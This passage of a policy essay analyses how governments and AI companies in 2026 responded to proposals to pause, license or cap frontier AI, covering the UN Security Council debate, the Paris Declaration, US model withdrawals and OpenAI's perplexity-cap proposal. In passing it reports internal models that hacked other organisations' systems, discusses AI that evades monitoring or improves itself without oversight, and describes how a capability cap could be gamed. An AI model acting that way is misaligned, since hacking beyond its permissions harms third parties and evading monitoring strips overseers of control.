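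The US opposed a halt, as the claim predicts for a leader, but it also opposed much weaker measures. The claim also predicts that a leader will accept a capability trigger it expects to control. Neither Trump nor Kratsios proposed one at the UN, but they objected to international control, which doesn't rule out a trigger that the US runs itself.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation, equal attention to development and security, and AI that benefits humanity, according to 尚 and 谭's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarized his position as a call for shared global governance. The Center on International Cooperation describes the two AI powers as having answered from opposite positions, which is fair with regard to institutions. But in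 calling for shared governance, China is demanding a say in the rules, not committing to any particular limit on what its companies build. Its support for common rules also doesn't extend to every subject, since it has abstained every year on resolutions that encourage talks about autonomous weapons.

Of the permanent members, France came closest to asking for a slower pace. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities must advance in step with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. If governments followed that principle, development would have to slow whenever safety research fell behind, but Barrot didn't propose a test for when that had happened. He urged states to write rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI, and compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age.

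The US proposed an international atomic authority in 1946, when it had a monopoly on the bomb, but in 2026 it rejects one for AI, where it also leads. Being ahead can't explain both positions, but how much control the US expected to have might, because a leading state has less use for an international body if it expects to be outvoted there. The US could probably have counted on a majority in 1946, but it was one of only five or six states that voted no when the General Assembly took up military AI in 2025.

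France's choice of the Security Council may reflect similar thinking. France trails in AI but has a veto on the Council, so a regime answerable to the Council would give it more influence than its computing power would. The Soviet Union wanted atomic control to answer to the Council for much the same reason. This is a guess about France's motive, and it could also have chosen the Council because it held the presidency that month.

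Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent. He said the heads of those companies were telling governments that preventing disaster could not be left to the companies, and that "they are right". He promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and to seek a single set of global standards.

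Russia's representative agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to decide on the controls for itself. Heaid any international dialogue should proceed by consensus and between governments, presumably in part because the Council had just heard from three chief executives. Russia has no developer at the frontier and the US has several, yet both want controls to stay national. Their agreement fits poorly with the claim that position in the race determines preferences, and a shared dislike of outside authority explains it more easily. The two countries have also voted together against resolutions on military AI since 2025.

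Of the Council's ten elected members, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia had signed the Call for Control two days earlier. The first list of signatories did not include Greece, Pakistan, the two Latin American members (Colombia and Panama) or the three African members (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia). Panama's absence is unlikely to reflect a general dislike of binding rules, since two months later it was among the countries pushing hardest for a quick treaty on autonomous weapons.

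### What the companies told the Council

The American executives who spoke at the Council meeting wanted more international rules than their government did. This complicates the common explanation that Washington opposes limits to protect its AI companies.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This is in form a conditional prohibition, with the burden of proof on the builder. How strict it is depends largely on who judges the evidence. A company judging its own evidence would face a far easier test than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires broad agreement among scientists. Altman also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and fast,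 accurate reporting of incidents.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a system for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Without such a system or something similar, a ban or a capability trigger would be of little use between rivals. Finally, he proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a duty to notify others of incidents that matter to global security.

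Delangue was more sceptical of alarm about AI. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful systems, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest, and he recommended open-source AI as a remedy. That remedy would also suit his company, Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have an interest in a common standard. It would bind their competitors, including Chinese ones, and a firm already at the frontier can afford expensive tests more easily than a newcomer. But the US government was not simply passing on its leading companies' wishes, or Kratsios would have given a different speech. Several American industry leaders had recently gone further and called for a coordinated slowdown.

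The fourth outside speaker was Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued for licensing frontier AI. Under a licence, a developer needs permission before it proceeds. Licensing could amount to a ban, a trigger or a formality, depending on what the licensing body requires and how often it refuses.

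### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed another text in Paris, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI from the US, and Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral AI and Synthesia from Europe and Canada. The US and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company.

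The signatories made three main commitments. First, they will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and a shared repository. Second, they accept responsibility according to their role, with developers following safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Third, they will share information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm, and provide protected channels for whistleblowers.

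Comparing the two texts shows what changed in seven weeks.

| | Call for Control, September | Paris Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Leaders of 20 states and the European Commission | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Independent evaluation | Part of companies' protocols, alongside mandatory tests before deployment | Third-party evaluation under national authorities; developers support it "where appropriate" |
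| International body | Explore creating an institution | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when a system crosses one | None |
| Ability to stop a system | Not covered | Developers must have it, including during training and internal use |

The later text drops the trigger to consult and mentions only a possible mechanism instead of a possible institution. Companies had to be willing to sign it, which may explain some of the change. But the two groups of governments also differed, with only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway on both lists, so the change doesn't prove that anyone weakened their position.

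The Paris text is stronger on one point, because developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can pause or shut down their models, even during training. This commitment covers the period before release, which the Call's testing requirement largely misses. Developers must be able to stop a system, but they decide whether to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted this. Their acceptance seems to resemble the claim's prediction that leaders will accept a halt they control, except that these leaders are companies and their government did not join.

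The Declaration's reliance on national authorities supports the same conclusion. An American company that signed would presumably answer to American regulators, even though the US government did not sign. The Declaration gives the nine signatory governments no new power over that company.

DW (2025) reported that Britain joined the US in refusing to sign the statement from an earlier Paris summit in February 2025, while China supported it. The statement called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. That September Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Security Council that "resilience" was the only way forward, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. By late 2026 Britain wanted global standards and had signed in Paris without the US.

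Britain trailed the US throughout, so its position in the race doesn't explain the change. The accidents of summer 2026 are a more likely cause. Britain may also have changed less than it seems. In 2025 its government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and neglected national security, so it may have been holding out for a tougher text.

China moved the other way, supporting the broad statement in 2025 but not signing the more technical one in 2026. The signatures don't show whether China refused or the host never invited it. If it refused, a plausible reason is that it wanted to avoid outside evaluators.

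### Red lines and the missing ban

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. That deadline is close, and neither joint text names the campaign. The Paris signatories list several earlier efforts they build on, including the company commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit and the Call for Control, but not the Red Lines call. Neither text lists forbidden capabilities. The Call for Control comes closest by referring to thresholds, but it defines none of them.

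People who have worked in government did support the campaign. Its *Individual Signatories* page lists Robert Orr, a former UN assistant secretary-general; Declan Deasy, a former director at the European Commission; and Jan Riise, a member of the Swedish parliament. They signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit any government.

Both joint texts also omit a ban on superintelligence. No call for one appears in coverage of the speeches by Guterres, Lula or the Council's five permanent members. But 128 statements to the Assembly mentioned AI, so another delegation may have asked for a ban.

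The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, welcomed the week's calls for pacing but wanted more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) listed measures he thought every country should take at once. They included licences before development as well as before release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better versions of themselves. He also wanted countries to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Trailing states with large markets could do this even if the US never agrees to anything.

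### The stated positions side by side

The table lists what each government or group asked for in these speeches and texts. A dash means the joint text, or the coverage of the speech, contains no position.

| State or group | Ban or pause | Capability trigger | Testing and reporting | Access and capacity | International rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejected | – | National oversight | Benefits for allies and partners | Rejected |
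| China | – | – | – | Development alongside security | Wants shared governance |
| Russia | – | – | National controls | – | Dialogue by consensus only |
| France | Pace to match control of risks | – | Stronger safeguards | – | Wants rules through the UN |
| Britain | – | – | Company transparency | – | Wants one set of standards |
| Brazil | – | – | Regulation of AI and large technology companies | – | – |
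| Call for Control: 20 states and the European Commission | – | Consultation only | Tests before deployment, shared incident reports | No wider gap in access; expertise for all regions | Explore an institution |
| Paris Declaration: nine governments | – | – | Common evaluation, incident reports | Results accessible across regions | Common framework, national authorities |

Testing and reporting have by far the most support of any part of the agenda, and they delay no one very much. Either a ban or a trigger would need them first, because no one can enforce a limit without a way to measure what it limits. So a government that signed up for testing may see it as a step toward stricter rules or as a way to avoid them.

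### How much the statements reveal

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by sending it. Most UN speeches nearly fit this definition. A president can praise human control of AI at the UN and then do nothing about it, and voters will rarely notice. If the speech pleases voters, the president may have reason to give it even when the government has no view on frontier AI.

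Joint texts are also hard to interpret because the least willing signatory tends to set the level of commitment. Suppose one government would accept a full ban, another a halt at a threshold, and a third only a meeting at a threshold. A text that all three sign will call for a meeting, and an observer who has only the text can't tell their positions apart. A signature therefore shows only that a government would accept at least what the text calls for, and the signatories could include both the strongest supporters of a ban and its opponents.

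A refusal to sign is more informative than a signature, if the state had the chance to sign. The United States objected to even a vague global governance structure, which suggests that a binding ban had no chance with this administration. We can't conclude the same about China, whose representative spoke warmly of shared governance but didn't say what China would give up for it.

What a signatory has at stake also matters. Iceland has no frontier developer, so mandatory tests would cost it nothing. Cohere is based in Canada and Mistral in France, and such tests would require both companies to pay for evaluations and disclose their models' weaknesses, so the two countries' signatures on the Paris text mean somewhat more. The Netherlands has more at stake than its AI companies, since the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A halt to frontier AI would hurt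 ASML's sales, but neither text calls for one.

Britain's G20 presidency could test whether states will go further. The group includes the US, China, Russia, India, Brazil and the large European economies, and it normally works by consensus. A single set of global standards would therefore need the agreement of the US government, which has rejected global governance of AI. Britain may have to choose between a weak text that the US will sign and a stronger one without US support.

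## What the United States and China do at home and agree with each other

In 2026 the Trump administration rejected international control of AI while restricting what American companies could release. The rules a government sets for its own developers are better evidence of its preferences than its speeches at the UN, because the rules delay products and annoy influential companies. They also involve no foreign inspectors, so concerns about sovereignty can't explain why a government adopts or rejects them.

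### The June order

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). This is stronger evidence than his UN speech that the lead matters to him, because no other country was asking him to sign anything. However, his reversal reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Companies that disliked the order may have appealed to the lead because they knew that argument would persuade him.

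Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. The order has federal agencies run classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access to it for up to 30 days before trusted partners, whom the government helps choose, receive it. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing.

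The order amounts to a mild capability trigger. It covers one capability, a developer that reaches the threshold can keep training, and showing the model to officials is voluntary. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing models at all, saying such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. But Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) warned clients that the arrangement could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

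### A trigger that Washington controls alone

The government went beyond the voluntary scheme within two weeks. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, describes a secret licensing system.

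In these cases the US government made every decision that determines whom a trigger favours. It chose which capability was a concern, assessed the models, declared that something had to stop and decided when the restriction would end. This fits the prediction that a leading state accepts triggers it controls.

However, these restrictions applied only to release. A company that withdraws a model from customers can still use it internally and train the next one, so the restriction may have cost Anthropic weeks of revenue without slowing frontier AI development in the US much. A trigger that halted training would be a much harder test of what the government would accept.

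The criteria are also unclear. The June order requires a threshold, so officials have presumably written one, but the tests are classified and the framework is secret. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The action against Anthropic came seven weeks before that deadline, which suggests officials decided the case as it arose. Members of Congress and outside groups have demanded the text, and some have sued for it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information, according to The Information.

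Secret criteria can work within the United States, where officials can tell a company directly what they want, but they would be useless in an agreement with China because no government can promise to respect a limit it isn't allowed to know.

The framework also exempts Chinese open-weight models. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration considered acting against them but held back after American technology companies objected. Chinese models therefore face fewer restrictions in the US than American ones do. A government using a trigger to protect its lead would be unlikely to slow its own companies while exempting their closest rivals. Export controls can protect a lead by keeping technology from foreigners, but in this case they also took the controlled models off the American market.

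Fear of what the models could do explains this better than the race does. King & Spalding note that the order followed growing concern about frontier models' hacking abilities. The July accidents can't have been the cause, since they came after both the order and the withdrawal. Industrial interests explain the exemption, because many American businesses use Chinese models to save money. David Edelman, a former White House official, said in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that Chinese open models cost about 5% as much as their American counterparts.

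### The White House Accord

After the summer's accidents, Trump turned to self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Developers monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
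- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The Accord contains no threshold and no duty to halt. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

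Google, Meta and xAI signed the Washington text but not the Paris Declaration six weeks later. The two texts have similar provisions, including outside evaluation, but the Paris Declaration also involves foreign governments and includes an ability to shut systems down. The three companies may have objected to those additions, or may have seen no reason to offend a president who rejects international rules.

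Some US states are making their own public rules. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. None of the leading developers is based in Illinois, so the state loses little by regulating them.

### Leading companies that want to slow down

The leading US AI companies have been more willing to slow down than their government. In July OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' systems. They paused training on new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Each company had in effect applied a trigger to itself and decided when to end its own pause.

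That month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to help pace the industry, Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. By September more than 1,300 had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories asked the government to back international efforts to slow automated AI development but didn't specify how. Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which may stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

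On 12 September Amodei said the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that the US was ahead of China and he wanted it to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that some guardrails might be needed but thought the critics were warning about "things that won't happen".

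The companies and the president disagreed about a slowdown even though both were in the leading country. Being ahead can't be the only factor, because then the developers furthest ahead should have opposed a slowdown most strongly. The clearest difference between the companies and the president is their beliefs about the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, a leader that fears catastrophe enough will join a pause, partly because the pause preserves its lead.

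Companies may also gain from a slowdown in ways that the government doesn't, since it could spare them an expensive race with one another. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that a few well-funded firms could most easily meet the testing and verification rules that OpenAI and Anthropic propose. She adds that not all American technology companies side with the two, citing Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

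The Trump administration gave two reasons for refusing to pause. On 8 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A pause that bound China would meet that objection. Trump went further on 26 September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, saying the US would not be "putting on brakes". He preferred not to cooperate with China on the technology because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

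That remark states the first prediction about as directly as a president could. But it doesn't prove that the lead decides his policy, because in the same conversation he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to stop, whether his country is ahead or behind. Edelman suspects that the race is mostly an after-the-fact justification for policies that US officials want for other reasons.

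### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on perplexity

In November OpenAI proposed a more exact kind of capability trigger. It uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are N tokens in the test, then

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens, and perplexity = e^loss.

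A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity scores and argued for using the measure to compare developers and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position but thought the need for common safety measures mattered more (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a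 concrete milestone.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they proposed a series of evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

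The proposal would let development continue up to a measured level, as under a capability trigger, but require the developer to prove its case for going further, as under a prohibition. This is stricter than anything the US government has publicly accepted. But the proposal comes from one of the companies it would restrain, and Pachocki did not say who would decide whether a milestone had been met.

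Limits of this kind would need frequent decisions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's scores for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit 0.05 below its current score in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

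### Why the measure matters to each competitor

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, lists them: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a developer can shift its score by changing how it trains or tests a model, and a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

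Some of OpenAI's older models illustrate the first problem. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A limit of 145 on the capability index would have done the opposite.

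In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining. He compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier as a whole. He concludes that a cap would at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. It might not, because companies would put more money into reinforcement learning if pretraining were capped, and progress there could speed up.

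A determined developer could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, because an imperfect standard could improve over time.

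They also worry about the capability gap between states. Companies under a cap would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use. If China stole those methods and was not under the cap, it could catch up quickly. If the US ended the cap, its companies could use all the methods they had saved up and jump ahead. Each government would have reason to fear what the other might do with them.

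The dispute over perplexity also shows why competitors care about the choice of measure. A cap on pretraining would first constrain the company that is best at pretraining, while one that gets more from reinforcement learning could keep improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training, and that its pretraining has improved sharply since. On this reading, a cap would have constrained OpenAI little in 2025 but would constrain it a lot today. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, unless a competitor is even further ahead in pretraining and would have to stop first.

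Outsiders can't tell from the published curves which company is ahead, because each company tests its models on its own private code. The curves show only how fast each company is improving. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a common test.

Kaplan would use several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also favours tracking how much of the model-building work is done by AI. Such measures relate more closely to the danger that worries both companies, that AI will improve itself without human oversight, but they are harder for outsiders to check than a loss figure, especially across a border.

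A perplexity cap would probably suit China better than the US. Chinese developers have much less computing power for pretraining and could keep improving their models in other ways. The US government could therefore object to the cap on competitive grounds, even though an American company proposed it.

### China's controls and its Shanghai organisation

According to Hajdari, Chinese developers must pass government safety and content reviews before releasing a model, but the rules don't cover later changes. The US says it does not want a formal approval requirement like this. Content review serves safety but also the Communist Party's wish to control information, so the system is weak evidence of how much the government fears losing control of AI. Still, it shows that China, too, prefers to run its own tests. The wish to control a trigger therefore doesn't depend on leading the race, which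 weakens the second prediction as a claim specifically about leaders.

The reviews do not stop China's developers from training more capable models. Industry observers told Hajdari that many of these developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability.

On 17 July Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no major Western democracy. Officials from Chinese ministries staff it, and Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Kazakhstan signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control two months later, so a country can join both camps' efforts.

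In his speech at the launch, Xi welcomed open-source AI as a "historic opportunity" and said that AI must always remain under human control. China can probably rely on a majority in the organisation, much as the US could in the atomic talks of 1946. So far the organisation's purpose seems to be sharing AI and shaping rules. Roytburg reports that Pakistan told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". She takes this partly as a complaint about US chip controls.

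Some capability triggers cannot be applied to open models. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, the company could switch off customers' access because the models ran on servers it controlled. Once Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K3, nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. A trigger would have to stop an open model before publication, because a test result that came later would be of little use.

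### A warning without a call to slow down

In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

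Chinese state media have published a more cautious position. China Daily ran an interview, republished in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development* under the heading "Better slow than sorry", in which the speaker worried that superintelligence might be "super-malevolent". The paper said the views were not necessarily its own. The interview shows that people in China can argue publicly for caution, but not that the government agrees.

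A government that fears extinction may still not support a ban. Chinese officials may think that research can keep the danger under control, or that slowing down would not help if the Americans carried on. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Communist Party is less worried about its own developers than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. If so, China should want limits on American AI but has no obvious reason to stop developing its own.

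Chinese leaders may also have been thinking about AI short of superintelligence. On the Brookings podcast in June, the China specialist Kyle Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning it was more interested in using AI throughout the economy than in reaching AGI. By November, jacquesthibs thought Chinese companies had begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". A government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon would have little reason to ban it, whatever its position in the race.

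### Why a close second might refuse both rules

China does not call for a ban in any of these official statements, which goes against the prediction that trailing states support prohibitions. But a state close behind the leader has its own reasons to refuse a ban, and these also depend on its position in the race.

A freeze would keep Chinese models some months behind American ones when, by many estimates, they are catching up. It would also leave China with far fewer chips than the United States. If the freeze covered new models but not data centres, American companies could keep adding computing power and use it when the freeze ended, which could leave China further behind than before. China might accept a freeze that also limited data centres or came with access to chips.

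A trigger set by the US would carry the opposite danger. American officials could certify their own companies' models and reject Chinese tests, so that only the leader could pass the limit. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster China Central Television published two conditions for talks that fit this concern. As the Center for American Progress describes them, the US would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition and prove that any rules bound its own companies equally, for example by making them accept outside audits.

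Those conditions leave room for a trigger that both countries control. The Center also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. A state that trusted neither a freeze nor its rival's judgment would want a shared test. China might also find it convenient to propose one if it expected the US to refuse, as the Soviet Union did when it called for a nuclear ban.

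There is little independent evidence of whether China expects to catch up. According to Roytburg, looser US chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese developers in the short term. Xi's request suggests that Chinese leaders also see chips as the obstacle, but a government confident of catching up could make it as easily as one afraid of falling behind. China's refusal to ask for a ban therefore can't be counted as support for the claim. Scepticism about superintelligence or a simple wish for growth would also lead to that refusal.

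### What the two governments have agreed

Before the September summit, the US wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that American and Chinese developers "police themselves" and share information. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI. Bessent said the US had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

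The two presidents gave different public accounts of their aims. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The remarks are compatible, since a government can believe in human control and still want no new limits.

The White House published a list of results late the next day. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the list included a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents. It didn't make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. China's foreign ministry confirmed "in-depth discussions" on AI and said it respected the American term "super intelligence".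 The remarks quoted in *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) don't mention the dialogue or the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". According to Bessent, the two leaders also agreed to keep people involved when armed forces make decisions with AI, but Voice of America reports that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Chinese account of the talks is brief and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes.

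| Item | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI, September | White House list of results | Whether it will discuss any limit |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | White House list of results | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Trump's remarks to reporters | What they are |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November | Bessent's remarks | Which decisions, and what involvement means |
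| AI under human control, September and November | Xi's remarks and China's account of the November talks | What either country must do |

The dialogue and the channel are the only specific arrangements in writing, and the document is one government's summary. Neither arrangement would slow AI development. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress had recommended five results, and the two countries achieved roughly two of them, the channel and a continuing dialogue. The White House list, as reported, contained no definition of a threat serious enough to justify slowing down, no promise to publish safety research and no joint statement on losing control of AI. Without that definition, the two countries have no basis for a capability trigger.

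The channel could still matter later for a capability trigger, because each country would need to learn quickly when the other's system had done something dangerous. It also gives a government some choice over what to reveal. The Australian government didn't learn of OpenAI's June break-in until September, so even an ally can wait months to hear of an incident.

The United States and China can keep a person involved in decisions to use force, as in their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, without limiting the models they train in the race to build frontier AI. This probably made agreement easier.

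Trump's change of tone between September and November might support the prediction that preferences follow expected position. In the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, two House committees concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind. A president who saw the lead shrinking would have more reason to bargain, as Vannevar Bush and James Conant did over the atomic bomb. But Trump had insisted in September that the US led "by a lot", and he gave no sign in November of thinking otherwise. He may have become more worried about the technology, since the title of jacquesthibs' article quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super". He was also meeting Xi in China with trade on the agenda, and a vague promise on AI did not require him to give anything up. Until the two governments say what the guardrails are, it remains possible that his view of limits has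 not changed.

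## What Europe and the Global South do in law, industry and diplomacy

China may be catching up, which makes its refusal to ask for a ban hard to interpret. Countries further behind are a clearer test of the claim. Europe has only a small share of the world's computing power, and most developing countries have no prospect of having a frontier developer. A freeze would set them back little in the race and would stop the gap from growing, so if the claim is right, they should want one more than anyone.

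### What the EU's AI Act bans

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. It contains both bans and a compute threshold, but neither caps how capable a model may become, so the Act does not prove that a trailing power favours such limits.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans particular uses of AI but doesn't limit how powerful a model a company can train. For example, nobody in the EU may use AI to predict from a personality profile alone that a person will commit a crime, or to read employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

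In July 2026 the EU added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. A company breaks the rule if it markets a system meant for such material, or one that predictably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards.

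Leaving development legal makes practical sense here, because a model that can edit a holiday photo has much the same capabilities as one that can fake a nude. The same reasoning would not apply to superintelligence, which could do harm before anyone sells it. But a list of banned uses is weak evidence that the EU would support a ban on development.

### What happens at 10^25 operations

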